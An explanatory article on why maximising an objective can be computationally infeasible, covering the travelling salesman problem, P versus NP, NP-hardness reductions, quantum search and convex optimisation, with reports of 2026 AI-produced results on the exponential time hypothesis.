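# Why maximising an objective can be computationally infeasible, and what real systems do instead

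## What does it take to find the best option?

Mathematical optimisation is the study of how to pick the best option from a set of permitted ones. For example, a haulier might want the shortest delivery round, or a hospital the cheapest rota that covers every shift. Economists likewise describe firms as maximising profit, and AI researchers often describe an agent as a system that maximises some measure of success.

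Finding the best option can take more computing than any machine could supply, even when the goal can be stated in one sentence. Computational complexity theory, a branch of computer science, explains why by studying how the work of solving a problem grows as the problem gets larger. For thousands of ordinary planning and design problems, nobody knows a method that always finds the best option and finishes in reasonable time on large cases. Most researchers think no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

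An optimisation problem consists of a set of options, constraints that rule some of them out, and an objective function, which gives each option a number. The optimiser looks for the allowed option with the largest number, or the smallest if the number measures something undesirable. The same theory covers both cases, because minimising a number is the same as maximising its negative.

The standard example is the travelling salesman problem. Given a list of cities and the distance between each pair, the task is to find the shortest route that visits every city exactly once and returns to the start. The options are routes, the constraint is that a route must meet those two requirements, and the objective function is total length. A particular list of cities and distances is an instance of the problem.

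In a very small instance, a depot sits on a straight road, with towns 1 km and 5 km to its east and another town 2 km to its west. These four places allow only three different round trips. A driver who always heads for the nearest place not yet visited goes 1 km east, 3 km back to the western town, 7 km to the far eastern town and 5 km home, for a total of 16 km. The other two trips are 14 km each. Both are global optima, meaning that no other permitted option beats them, though others may tie. The driver's rule is a heuristic, a method that tends to find good solutions but does not guarantee an optimum or any fixed closeness to one.

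Comparing all three trips proves that 14 km is the minimum, but there is a quicker proof. The two outermost towns lie 7 km apart, and any round trip has to cover that stretch at least twice, so no tour can be shorter than 14 km. This limit is called a lower bound, and a tour whose length equals a lower bound must be optimal. On large instances, proving that a tour is optimal can take far longer than finding it. Keld Helsgaun found a tour of 24,978 places in Sweden in March 2003, and researchers took another fourteen months to show that no tour was shorter, as Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* recounts.

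Many programs search by improving an option they already have. Given a tour, a program can remove two of its links, reconnect the loose ends the other way, and keep the result if it is shorter. When no such exchange helps, the tour is a local optimum, meaning that no nearby tour is shorter, though a distant one may be. Which tours count as nearby depends on the exchanges the program tries. With four cities, a single exchange can turn any tour into any other, so every local optimum is also a global one. With more cities, a program can stop at a tour that only a larger rearrangement would shorten.

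### Counting the tours

One way to be certain of the shortest tour is to measure them all. We can fix the starting city, since a round trip has the same length wherever it begins. For n cities, there are then n − 1 choices for the next stop, n − 2 for the one after, and so on. This gives (n − 1)! orders, the product of all whole numbers from 1 to n − 1. Each tour is counted twice, once in each direction, so there are (n − 1)!/2 different tours. For four cities that is three, as above.

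For 20 cities the formula gives about 6 × 10¹⁶ tours, and for 30 cities about 4 × 10³⁰, more than 70 trillion times as many. Suppose a machine measures 10¹⁸ tours per second, which is generous, because the largest supercomputers perform single arithmetic operations at roughly that rate. It would finish 20 cities in 0.06 seconds but need about 140,000 years for 30.

Having many options does not by itself make a problem hard, as a close relative of the salesman's problem shows. Suppose a company wants to connect 20 villages using as little cable as possible, and a signal may pass through any number of villages on its way. The company needs a spanning tree, which is a set of links that joins all the points without forming a loop.

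There are 20¹⁸ spanning trees on 20 labelled points, or about 2.6 × 10²³, more than four million times the number of tours. We can derive this count by encoding each tree as a list of numbers. With the points numbered from 1 to 20, we find the lowest-numbered point that has only one link, write down its neighbour's number, and delete the point. Repeating this until two points remain gives a list of 18 numbers, each between 1 and 20. Every such list corresponds to exactly one tree, so there are 20¹⁸ trees.

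Yet a simple rule finds the tree with the shortest total length almost at once. It sorts the 190 possible links from shortest to longest and goes down the list, accepting each link unless it would close a loop, until it has accepted 19. Computer scientists call such a rule greedy because it takes whatever looks best at each step and never revises a choice.

Here the greedy rule always finds a cheapest tree. At any stage, the accepted links divide the villages into connected groups. Suppose the rule now accepts a link between villages in two different groups, and consider a cheapest tree that contains all the earlier choices but not this link. That tree must still connect the two villages by some path, and somewhere the path leaves the first village's group by another link. This other link was also available, so it cannot be shorter than the one accepted. Replacing it with the accepted link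 gives a spanning tree that costs no more. Each choice therefore belongs to some cheapest tree that also contains all the earlier choices, so the links accepted by the end form a cheapest tree.

The same argument fails for the salesman because a tour must be a single loop with exactly two links at every city, so swapping one link for another nearly always produces something that isn't a tour. The driver on the straight road added 2 km to the trip at the second step by turning back to the nearer western town instead of continuing east, and no later step could make up for it.

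Theorists have long been working on much finer questions about spanning trees. The previous fastest method without random steps took time proportional to the size of the network, multiplied by a factor that stays below five for any network that could physically exist. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports a preprint that removes this factor, by Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song, who credit the main ideas to an AI model, 6.2 Astra.

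How hard a problem is, then, depends on whether it has some structure that lets a method discard most options without looking at them. The travelling salesman problem has some structure of this sort, and in 1962 Richard Bellman and, independently, Michael Held and Richard Karp published a method that exploits it.

Suppose that the salesman has left the start, passed through a certain set of ten cities, and now stands in one of them. The best way to finish the tour depends on which cities he has visited and where he is. It does not depend on the order in which he visited them. There are 9! = 362,880 orders that end in that city, and the method needs to remember only the length of the shortest. Write D(S, e) for the length of the shortest path that leaves the start, visits every city in the set S and ends at the city e. Then:

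D(S, e) = the smallest value, over the other cities d in S, of D(S without e, d) + distance(d, e).

The method fills in a table of these values, starting with sets of one city, then two, and so on up to the full set. The last step adds the journey home from each possible final city and takes the shortest total. Building a large answer from stored answers to smaller questions is called dynamic programming. There are at most about n × 2ⁿ combinations of a set and a final city, and each takes up to n comparisons, so the calculation needs about n²2ⁿ steps.

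For 30 cities that is about 10¹² steps, or sixteen minutes at a billion steps a second. The machine that needed 140,000 years to measure every tour would finish in a millionth of a second. For 100 cities the method needs about 10³⁴ steps, far fewer than the 10¹⁵⁵ or so tours, but the same machine would still need 400 million years.

### How running time grows

The greedy rule runs in polynomial time and the Held–Karp method in exponential time, a distinction central to complexity theory. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length n, such as n² or n³. It runs in exponential time if each added item multiplies the work by some factor, as in 2ⁿ, where every item doubles it. The table gives running times at a billion steps a second, including a column for measuring every tour.

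| Size n | n³ steps | 2ⁿ steps | (n − 1)!/2 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 microsecond | 1 microsecond | 0.2 milliseconds |
| 20 | 8 microseconds | 1 millisecond | 2 years |
| 30 | 27 microseconds | 1 second | 10¹⁴ years |
| 50 | 0.1 milliseconds | 13 days | 10⁴⁶ years |
| 100 | 1 millisecond | 4 × 10¹³ years | 10¹³⁹ years |

At size 10 the n³ and 2ⁿ columns are equal, and small tests would not tell the two algorithms apart.

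Faster hardware only slightly increases the size of the problems that exponential algorithms can solve. On a machine a thousand times faster, an n³ algorithm can handle an input ten times as large in the same time, because 10³ is 1,000, while a 2ⁿ algorithm can handle only about ten more items, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. For Held–Karp, which has an additional factor of n², the limit rises from 30 cities to 39. For measuring every tour, it rises from 20 to 22. Using a thousand of the original machines instead would give at most the same gains, even if they divided the work perfectly.

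For these reasons theorists use polynomial time as a formal stand-in for "feasible". It is imperfect, because an algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps is polynomial but needs about 10³⁰ steps even for an input of size two. But algorithms for practical problems seldom have exponents anywhere near that large, and once someone finds a polynomial algorithm for a problem, researchers have often been able to lower the exponent.

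Physics limits how much computation any hardware can do. In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Lloyd uses a theorem of quantum mechanics that a system's energy limits how many elementary operations it can perform per second. He applies this limit to all the matter in the observable universe over its whole age and finds that it could have performed no more than about 10¹²⁰ operations on about 10⁹⁰ bits of memory. The calculation ignores factors of two or six and depends on a standard model of cosmic history, so it is accurate only to the nearest power of ten or so. For comparison, he estimates that all man-made computers up to 2001 had performed no more than about 2 × 10³¹ operations.

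A warehouse deciding which of 400 products to stock has 2⁴⁰⁰ possible plans, or about 2.6 × 10¹²⁰. Checking every one would take more than the 10¹²⁰ operations that Lloyd estimates the universe could have performed since the Big Bang. In the travelling salesman problem, measuring every tour would exceed that limit at 82 cities. The Held–Karp algorithm would exceed it at about 380 cities, but its table would outgrow the universe's estimated 10⁹⁰ bits of memory at around 290.

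Quantum computers would not change this limit much. Grover's algorithm, the best-known quantum method for searching through unstructured options, needs roughly the square root of the usual number of steps, which would raise the limit from 400 choices to about 800. The cable company's problem is not subject to this limit. With 400 villages, it has 79,800 possible links to sort, which a laptop does in a fraction of a second, although the number of spanning trees has more than a thousand digits.

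### P, NP and NP-hard

Held–Karp's slowness does not rule out a faster algorithm. To reason about every possible algorithm at once, complexity theorists usually work with yes-or-no questions. For the travelling salesman problem, the question is whether a given instance has a tour no longer than L.

The change loses little, because anyone who could answer that question quickly could also find the best tour quickly. If distances are whole kilometres and no tour is longer than a million kilometres, they could find the optimal length with about 20 questions, each halving the remaining range. To find the tour, they could then make one link enormously long and ask whether a tour of the optimal length still exists. If it does, they leave the link that long; if not, they restore its original length. Once they have tested every link this way, the links they restored form an optimal tour. For 100 cities,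 this takes 4,950 more questions.

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm can decide in polynomial time. One example is whether villages can be joined with at most a given length of cable. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that can be checked in polynomial time. (The letters stand for "nondeterministic polynomial", after an older definition, and do not mean "not polynomial".) The salesman's question is in NP because a tour within the limit is itself the proof, which can be checked by confirming that it visits each city once and adding up the distances. A "no" answer has no obvious short proof, since it is a claim about every tour. Every problem in P is also in NP, because a checker can ignore the proof and solve the problem directly.

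Another example is finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another, which complexity theorist Lance Fortnow describes in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). A computer can check a given list of 300 names by looking up only 44,850 pairs. But Fortnow writes that nobody knows a way to find such a list that is significantly faster than trying every group of 300.

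A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, meaning that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for all of them. Theorists prove this with reductions, which are fast translations of one problem into another. Finding the shortest tour is NP-hard, as are tens of thousands of other problems in scheduling, packing, design and logic. Many of these translate into one another, so a fast method for one would give a fast method for all of them. If P ≠ NP, no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm. A problem without such an algorithm is called intractable, so calling the salesman's problem intractable assumes that P ≠ NP.

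NP-hardness concerns the worst case, meaning the hardest instance of a given size, so an NP-hard problem can still have many easy instances. When all the cities lie along one straight road, for example, the best tour runs to one end, then to the other, and back to the start, however many cities there are. A problem is intractable if no single algorithm is fast on every instance, but the instances on which a given algorithm is slow may be common or rare in practice.

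Nobody has proved that P ≠ NP. The intuition in its favour is that finding a solution ought to be harder than recognising one. A proof would have to show that every efficient algorithm fails, including those no one has thought of yet, and Fortnow sees no good way to do that.

Most theorists think that P ≠ NP. William Gasarch of the University of Maryland has polled them three times, and the third poll was published in 2019 in Hemaspaandra's *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100*. Of its 124 respondents, 88% answered that P ≠ NP, up from 83% in 2012 and 61% in 2002. Changes in the questionnaire may explain some of the rise. In 2002 people replied freely, and 22% said that they did not know. In 2019 they used an online form, which Gasarch suspects made them more likely to give a plain yes or no. On his blog, Computational Complexity (2019), he estimates agreement at 99% among people who,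 in his judgement, have thought about the problem a lot. He lists Donald Knuth and Moshe Vardi among the serious people who think that P = NP.

In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each said that one of their models had disproved a related belief, the exponential time hypothesis, as The Standard reported in *Shock, vindication, regret*. 3-SAT is the problem of setting on-off switches to satisfy a list of conditions that involve three switches each. The hypothesis holds that the worst-case running time of any algorithm for 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of switches. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who proposed the hypothesis, joined Ryan Williams, a prominent doubter, in organising an independent review. Aaronson already writes of the hypothesis as refuted.

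Even if the refutation stands, P = NP does not follow, because there is a great deal of room between polynomial and exponential. An algorithm that took 2^√n steps would be enough to overturn the hypothesis. On 10,000 switches it would need 2¹⁰⁰ steps, about 10³⁰, where an n³ algorithm would need 10¹². (The running times that the companies announced are different from this illustration.)

In November both companies released proofs of a conjecture Leslie Valiant made in 1979, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. It holds that no short sequence of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent, the sum of products you get by changing every minus sign in the formula for a matrix's determinant to a plus. Proof-checking software has accepted Anthropic's argument, according to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*, but no human mathematician has checked it, according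 to the company's own documentation. The proof leaves P versus NP open, according to the paper. As Eurasia Review explains, the algebraic problem corresponds to adding up a term for every possible tour, and a program that needs only one tour within budget never has to compute such a sum.

Aaronson had put his confidence in P ≠ NP at 97%. He lowered it to 95% after the news about 3-SAT and raised it to 96% after the algebraic result. He thinks a proof of P ≠ NP might now come at any time, but Fortnow does not expect one in his lifetime, by human or machine. Fortnow also points out that an answer might matter less in practice than the formal question suggests. P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use, and even if P differs from NP, existing software could work well on the instances people care about.

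## How is a simple-sounding problem shown to be intractable?

Theorists show that a problem such as the travelling salesman problem is NP-hard by building a chain of reductions. The chain must start from a problem into which every problem in NP can be translated.

The first such problem was satisfiability, or SAT, from Stephen Cook's 1971 paper *The Complexity of Theorem-Proving Procedures*. An instance is a formula whose variables can each be true or false, and the question is whether any choice of values makes the formula true. We can write the formula as a list of clauses that must all hold. The clause (x or not-y or z) holds if at least one of x, not-y and z is true. Each of these three is a literal, meaning a variable or its negation. In 3-SAT, every clause has three literals.

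### Turning a computation into a formula

Every problem in NP has a program that checks proposed proofs in polynomial time. Cook described a run of such a program in logic. He modelled the program as a Turing machine, a minimal model of a computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time on a long tape. A machine that runs for T steps can reach at most T squares of tape, so a table with T rows and T columns can record the tape's contents throughout the run. Cook introduced a variable for each possible fact about the run, such as "square 7 holds a 1 at step 12" or "the machine is reading square 7 at step 12".

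He then wrote clauses that only a valid, accepting run can satisfy. Some require the machine to read exactly one square at each step, and each square to hold exactly one symbol. Others fix the input and require each step to follow from the previous one by the machine's rules. A final clause requires the machine to accept. In the modern version of the argument, the clauses don't specify the contents of the squares that hold the proposed proof. The formula is then satisfiable exactly when there is a proof the checker would accept, meaning the answer to the original question is yes.

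The formula is long, but its length is at most a fixed power of T, so a computer can write it down in polynomial time. The construction requires only that the original problem have a fast checker, so it works equally well for tours, hospital rotas and groups of mutual friends.

Leonid Levin reached the same result independently in the Soviet Union and published it in 1973. He framed it in terms of finding solutions and gave six problems with this universal property. Johnson (2012), in *A Brief History of NP-Completeness, 1954–2012*, credits both men with the concept of NP-completeness. A problem is NP-complete if it is NP-hard and belongs to NP. The theorem that SAT is NP-complete is now called the Cook–Levin theorem.

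Cook also showed that SAT remains hard when each clause has at most three literals, a version called 3-SAT. We can replace (a or b or c or d) with two clauses, (a or b or p) and (not-p or c or d), where p is a new variable. Some value of p satisfies both new clauses exactly when at least one of the four original literals is true. Repeating this step shortens every long clause to three literals, so a fast algorithm for 3-SAT would give one for SAT.

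A year later, Karp (1972), in *Reducibility among Combinatorial Problems*, extended the result to 21 problems, including knapsack packing, graph colouring and a yes-or-no form of integer programming. He concluded that either all of them have polynomial-time algorithms or none do. Karp (2010), introducing a reprint of the paper, recalls that most of the reductions were easy to find. He could not find the one for the problem of finding a loop that visits every point of a network once, which Eugene Lawler and Robert Tarjan each supplied. He also could not classify linear programming or testing whether a number is prime. Other researchers later found polynomial-time algorithms for both.

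### One reduction in full

In the maximum independent set problem, we have a network of points, some of them joined by links, and want to choose as many points as possible with no two joined. A host faces this problem when inviting as many people as possible from a list on which certain pairs refuse to meet. To prove it NP-hard, we translate 3-SAT into it. Take this formula:

(x or y or z) and (not-x or not-y or z) and (x or not-y or not-z)

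Each clause has a triangle whose corners are labelled with the clause's literals. An edge also joins any two corners in different triangles if their labels contradict each other, such as x and not-x. The subscripts below show which triangle a corner belongs to.

| Clause | Corners of its triangle | Links to later triangles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x₁, y₁, z₁ | x₁ to not-x₂; y₁ to not-y₂; y₁ to not-y₃; z₁ to not-z₃ |
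| 2 | not-x₂, not-y₂, z₂ | not-x₂ to x₃; z₂ to not-z₃ |
| 3 | x₃, not-y₃, not-z₃ | none |

The network has nine points, which form three triangles, and fifteen links, nine of which are the triangles' sides. An independent set can contain at most one corner of each triangle, so it can have at most three points. The claim is that an independent set of three points exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

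Suppose first that some choice of values satisfies the formula. Every clause then contains at least one true literal, so we can pick a corner with a true literal from each triangle. No link joins any of these three corners, because they lie in different triangles and their literals are all true at once, so no two contradict each other. For instance, if x is true and y and z are false, we can pick x₁, not-y₂ and x₃.

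Now suppose we have three unjoined points. They must come from three different triangles. We make each chosen literal true, which is always possible because no two of them contradict each other, and give any remaining variable either value. Every clause now has a true literal. For example, if the points are z₁, z₂ and not-y₃, we make z true and y false, and x can be either.

When a formula has no solution, the largest independent set has fewer points than the formula has clauses. For example, with three variables, there are eight ways to place the negations in a clause that uses all three. Each of these eight clauses rules out a different one of the eight possible settings, so a formula containing all of them has no solution. Its network has eight triangles, but the largest independent set has only seven points.

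The translation is fast. A formula with 1,000 clauses produces 3,000 points, and a program has to compare about 4.5 million pairs of literals to draw the links. Anyone with a fast algorithm for independent set could therefore solve 3-SAT quickly and, by Cook's theorem, every other problem in NP. Translating in the other direction, from independent set to 3-SAT, would show only that independent set is no harder than 3-SAT, which already follows from its being in NP.

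Cook linked the pairs of literals that are compatible, rather than those that conflict, and looked for a group in which every point is linked to every other. Finding 300 people on Facebook who are all friends with each other is the same problem, so the same argument shows that the problem is NP-hard when the size of the group is part of the input.

### From yes or no to the best option

The reduction concerns the yes-or-no question of whether the network contains k points, no two of which are joined. As with the salesman's tours, anyone who could answer this question quickly could also find the largest such set quickly. They would first find its size by repeatedly halving the range of possible sizes, then find the set by testing the points one at a time. For 3,000 points, the first step takes twelve questions and the second takes 3,000 more.

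Optimising is never much harder than answering the yes-or-no version, provided that the scores are whole numbers of reasonable length, because each answer can halve the range of possible scores. If a cost in whole pence could lie anywhere between 0 and 10¹⁸, finding the lowest would take only about 60 questions. Optimising is also at least as hard as the yes-or-no version, since knowing the optimum settles every such question.

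### Proving that nothing better exists

It is easy to check that seven given points are unjoined, but showing that no set of eight exists means ruling out every group of eight points in the network, and a large network has too many to list. Such claims belong to coNP, the class of yes-or-no problems whose "no" answers have short, quickly checkable proofs. The question "Does every set of unjoined points have fewer than eight members?" is in coNP because a single set of eight unjoined points proves that the answer is no.

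Sometimes a "yes" has a short proof as well. In the network built from three clauses, counting the triangles proves that no independent set has four points. In the network built from eight clauses, the maximum is seven, but counting the triangles proves only that it is at most eight. We needed an extra argument about the eight possible settings, and there is no known way to find a short argument of that kind for every network.

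If every true claim of this sort had a short proof, the classes NP and coNP would be the same, which most theorists doubt. A fast algorithm can settle a "no" as easily as a "yes", so every problem in P belongs to both classes. If the two classes differ, then P ≠ NP.

For some problems, a theorem guarantees a short proof that the best value can be reached and another that nothing better is possible. In a network of pipes, the greatest flow from one point to another equals the smallest total capacity of any set of pipes whose removal would separate them. If an engineer finds a flow of 10 litres a second and a cut of the same capacity, each proves that the other is optimal. Karp says that Jack Edmonds's emphasis on such theorems influenced his own work.

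No known theorem of this kind covers every instance of the travelling salesman problem. According to Eurasia Review, Helsgaun's tour in the Swedish case measured 855,597 units, and by June 2003 researchers had proved that no tour could be shorter than 855,528. They spent almost another year closing that gap of less than 0.01 per cent. The whole computation took the equivalent of about 85 years on one computer.

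### Small changes in wording

How a problem sounds is a poor guide to how hard it is to solve. Each row of this table pairs a problem that has a polynomial-time algorithm with a closely related one that is NP-hard.

| Polynomial time | NP-hard |
|---|---|
| Shortest path: find the shortest way from A to B | Longest simple path: find the longest way from A to B that visits no place twice |
| Minimum cut: split a network into two parts with the least total capacity between them | Maximum cut: split it with the most |
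| Linear programming: maximise a weighted sum under linear limits, with fractions allowed | Integer programming: do the same in whole numbers |
| 2-SAT: decide whether all of a list of two-literal clauses can hold together | MAX-2-SAT: make as many of them hold as possible |

Maximising a number is the same as minimising its negative, but changing the sign in the first two rows takes us outside the cases that the fast algorithms cover, because they assume that lengths and capacities are not negative. On a road map with ordinary lengths, visiting a place twice never makes a path shorter, so a program looking for the shortest path needs to store only the best distance to each place. When we look for the longest path instead, going round in circles would add length, so the program must keep track of which places it has already used.

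In the third row, whole numbers can express yes-or-no choices. If 1 means true and 0 means false, the clause (x or not-y or z) becomes the inequality x + (1 − y) + z ≥ 1. A program that could solve all such inequalities in whole numbers could solve 3-SAT. If fractions are allowed, setting every variable to one half makes the left side 1.5 and satisfies every three-literal clause. This easy version therefore always has a solution, so finding one doesn't show whether the formula can be true.

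2-SAT is easy because setting one variable can force the value of another. If (x or y) must hold and x is false, y has to be true, which may in turn force another variable. A program can give a variable a value and follow the consequences. If there is no contradiction, every clause containing a variable it has set is satisfied, and it never has to revisit those choices. If there is a contradiction, it tries the opposite value, and if that fails too, the formula has no solution. With three literals in a clause, making one false still leaves a choice between the other two, so neither is forced. Clauses don't force values in MAX-2-SAT either, because it allows some of them to be left unsatisfied.

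Changing a problem's wording can also make it harder than any problem in NP is thought to be, as happens in some kinds of planning under uncertainty. For some NP-hard problems, even finding a solution close to the best is NP-hard.

### What the barrier rests on

The reductions are proven, but calling an NP-hard problem intractable assumes that P ≠ NP. Cook made clear that he had not proved this, and said that a proof that SAT lies outside P would be a "major breakthrough in complexity theory".

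By early December 2026 the field had accepted no proof that P equals NP or that it doesn't, and the Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the problem as unsolved, according to Eurasia Review. Even a proof published in a journal may not be accepted. In 2025 *Frontiers of Computer Science* published an article claiming to prove P ≠ NP by showing that SAT requires exhaustive search. Allender and Williams (2025) replied in *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"* that the article falls far short of a proof because it makes an unwarranted assumption about all possible SAT algorithms.

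The exponential time hypothesis is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. Theorists used it to draw sharper conclusions because reductions carry its exponential lower bound on 3-SAT to other problems. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* notes that hundreds of papers start from it.

The refutations that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in October would rule out this assumption but not P ≠ NP. Aaronson (2026), in *Podcasts about the Topic*, gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as roughly exp(n/√log n). Assuming natural logarithms and no hidden constants, a formula with a million variables would need a number of steps about 117,000 digits long. Trying every setting of the variables would need a number about 301,000 digits long, so the algorithm is vastly faster but still useless in practice.

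Anthropic's algorithm may be even further from practical use. Voss (2026) reports in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* that it is faster than trying every setting only above 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ variables. That figure comes from a news site, and the abstract of Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives no such threshold. According to the abstract, the algorithm counts all the satisfying settings rather than only determining whether one exists.

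Both companies say they have formalised their results in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step of a proof. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that the formal version of OpenAI's result proves a slightly weaker time bound than the paper, but one that would still refute the hypothesis. Enter.co reports that the three researchers organising the review of OpenAI's work have said their involvement is not a certification.

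If the proofs stand, the lower bounds that assumed the hypothesis lose their support, but the reductions behind them remain valid. Ramamohan Paturi, one of the people who proposed the hypothesis, similarly says in The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science’s biggest assumptions* that the research built around it will not disappear. Some of those reductions can now be used to derive algorithms instead of lower bounds. For example, Impagliazzo, Paturi and Francis Zane proved in 2001 that a subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT would yield one for independent set.

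The episode bears on P ≠ NP in one respect. The case for P ≠ NP rests partly on decades of effort having produced no counterexample, as the case for the exponential time hypothesis did. But refuting P ≠ NP would take a far larger improvement than refuting the hypothesis did. Aaronson also notes that the hundreds of results OpenAI released in early October did not include P ≠ NP, and he doubts this was for lack of trying.

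Faster hardware and better exponential-time algorithms make larger instances solvable, but only a polynomial-time algorithm for some NP-hard problem would remove the barrier entirely. It would also threaten most encryption, which depends on certain problems being hard to solve. But the cryptographer Nicky Mouha says in Axios' *AI’s assault on the impossible* (2026) that codes would then be "theoretically breakable, though not necessarily broken in practice".

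### What quantum computers change

Grover's algorithm, published in 1996, also makes larger searches feasible. A quantum computer can hold a combination of all N options at once. Each option has a number called an amplitude, and the chance of reading out that option is the square of its amplitude. Every amplitude starts at 1/√N, so a reading at that point would be no better than a random guess. If one option is correct, each round of the algorithm raises its amplitude, by about 2/√N at first and by less later. After roughly 0.8 × √N rounds, the amplitude is close to 1 and a reading almost certainly gives the right answer.

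For a formula with n variables, this replaces 2ⁿ trials with about 2ⁿᐟ² rounds, which halves the exponent. At a billion rounds a second, far beyond any existing quantum computer, 100 variables would take about ten days instead of 4 × 10¹³ years, but 200 variables would still take 3 × 10¹³ years. Charles Bennett and colleagues proved in 1997 that no quantum algorithm can do substantially better if all it can do is test options one by one, so a larger gain would have to come from the structure of the problem.

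Ordinary algorithms use a problem's structure, which often saves more steps than Grover's algorithm saves by ignoring it. For 30 cities, a Grover search over all the tours would need about 2 × 10¹⁵ rounds, while Held–Karp needs 10¹² steps on an ordinary machine. For 3-SAT, classical algorithms that make random choices take about 1.31ⁿ steps, compared with 1.41ⁿ for a plain Grover search. Combining the two approaches can help, but the running time is still exponential.

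A newer method, decoded quantum interferometry, does exploit structure. Stephen Jordan of Google Quantum AI and colleagues published it in *Nature* in 2025. The method prepares a quantum state in which better options have larger amplitudes. To do this, it turns the optimisation problem into one of decoding, which means recovering a message corrupted by errors. When the matching error-correcting code has a fast decoder, the method can find good solutions quickly.

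Jordan and colleagues' main example asks for a polynomial, a formula such as 3 + 2x + x², that meets as many conditions as possible. Each condition gives an input and lists about half of the possible outputs as acceptable. All the arithmetic is on remainders after division by a prime number. Suppose the polynomial has one adjustable coefficient for every ten conditions. The simplest classical approach chooses the coefficients to meet a tenth of the conditions and meets half of the rest by luck, for a total of 55%. Jordan and colleagues' quantum method meets about 72%, and they knew of no classical algorithm that could match it in polynomial time.

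That is evidence of a quantum advantage over the classical algorithms known at the time on one highly structured problem. The method does not find the optimum for NP-hard problems in general. Later in 2025, Ojas Parekh found that it offers no advantage on maximum cut, because a classical algorithm can find the exact optimum in polynomial time wherever the method's guarantee is better than trivial.

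## Is maximising easier when the choices vary smoothly?

The choices in the last section were all-or-nothing, such as whether a variable is true or a guest is on the list. Many other choices vary smoothly. A refinery can set a furnace to any temperature within a range, and an investor can put any fraction of her money into a share. When we allowed fractions earlier, integer programs became linear programs, which are much easier to solve. With smooth choices, the objective also has a slope, which we can use to find small changes that improve it.

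Gradient descent is the standard method that uses slopes. It minimises a function f by stepping downhill again and again:

next x = x − η∇f(x)

Here x is the list of current settings, the gradient ∇f(x) lists the slope of f with respect to each setting, and η controls the length of the step. To maximise f, the method adds the gradient instead of subtracting it. Whether the steps end at a global optimum depends on the shape of f.

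### Convex functions

A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph, as with a bowl. A set of options is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its members. A convex problem is to find the lowest point of a convex function over a convex set or, equivalently, the highest point of an upside-down bowl over that set.

In a convex problem, every local minimum is also a global minimum. Suppose x is a local minimum but the objective has a lower value at some permitted point y. The straight line joining these two points on the graph slopes downward from x to y, and the graph lies on or below that line because the problem is convex. The objective is therefore lower than at x everywhere between x and y, including right next to x, so x can't be a local minimum.

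The function (x² − 1)² + 0.2x is not convex. It has one valley near x = −1, with a height of about −0.2, and another near x = 1, with a height of about 0.2. Gradient descent with short steps, starting from x = 2, stops in the higher valley, and you can't tell from the slope there that a lower one exists.

With only one variable, we could plot the graph, but with many, it matters far more whether the function is convex. Quadratic functions, which are sums of multiples of variables, their squares and their pairwise products, are one example. Liberti (2019), in *Undecidability and Hardness in Mixed-Integer Nonlinear Programming*, reports that a polynomial-time algorithm can minimise any convex quadratic under linear constraints, while minimising nonconvex ones is NP-hard.

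### A clique inside a quadratic

A clique is a set of points in a network in which every two points share a link, like the group of mutual friends on Facebook. Let ω be the number of points in the largest clique. We can write the network as a table A, called its adjacency matrix, with a 1 in row i and column j if points i and j share a link, and a 0 otherwise. Now spread a total weight of 1 over the points, with no negative weights, and score the result by

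xᵀAx = 2 × (the sum of xᵢxⱼ over all links between points i and j).

In 1965 Theodore Motzkin and Ernst Straus proved that the highest possible score is exactly 1 − 1/ω.

For example, a graph might have a triangle of points a, b and c, with a fourth point d linked only to a. If the letters also stand for the weights, the score is 2(ab + ac + bc + ad). The largest clique is the triangle, so the maximum should be 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. Giving each corner of the triangle a third of the weight gives that score, since 2 × 3 × 1/9 = 2/3.

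No other choice of weights does better. Because b and d share no link, the score has no bd term. Moving all of d's weight to b changes the score by 2cd, which is never negative, so we can set d to zero without lowering the score. That leaves the triangle, where a + b + c = 1. Squaring both sides gives 2(ab + ac + bc) = 1 − (a² + b² + c²). The sum of squares is smallest, at 1/3, when the three weights are equal, so the highest possible score is 2/3.

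The same two steps work for any network. Whenever two unlinked points both have weight, we can move all their weight to one of them without lowering the score. We can repeat this until the points that still have weight form a clique. If that clique has k points, the score is at most 1 − 1/k, and this limit is highest for the largest clique.

Anyone who could maximise this smooth function quickly could therefore find ω quickly, and finding ω is NP-hard. An approximate maximum would be enough, because in a network of n points the scores for consecutive clique sizes differ by more than 1/n². For 1,000 points, seven correct decimal places would determine the size of the largest clique.

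Local optima can also trap a search here. Suppose the network has a triangle and a separate pair of linked points. Splitting the weight equally between the two points in the pair gives a score of 1/2. More than six-sevenths of the weight would have to move to the triangle before the score rose above 1/2 again.

SAT can also be written as a quadratic minimisation problem. Once variables can take fractional values, the inequalities that encode a formula no longer determine whether it is satisfiable. Liberti describes a remedy that keeps the inequalities and minimises the sum of x(1 − x) over all the variables. Each term is zero when x is 0 or 1 and peaks at 1/4 when x is one half. The minimum is zero exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

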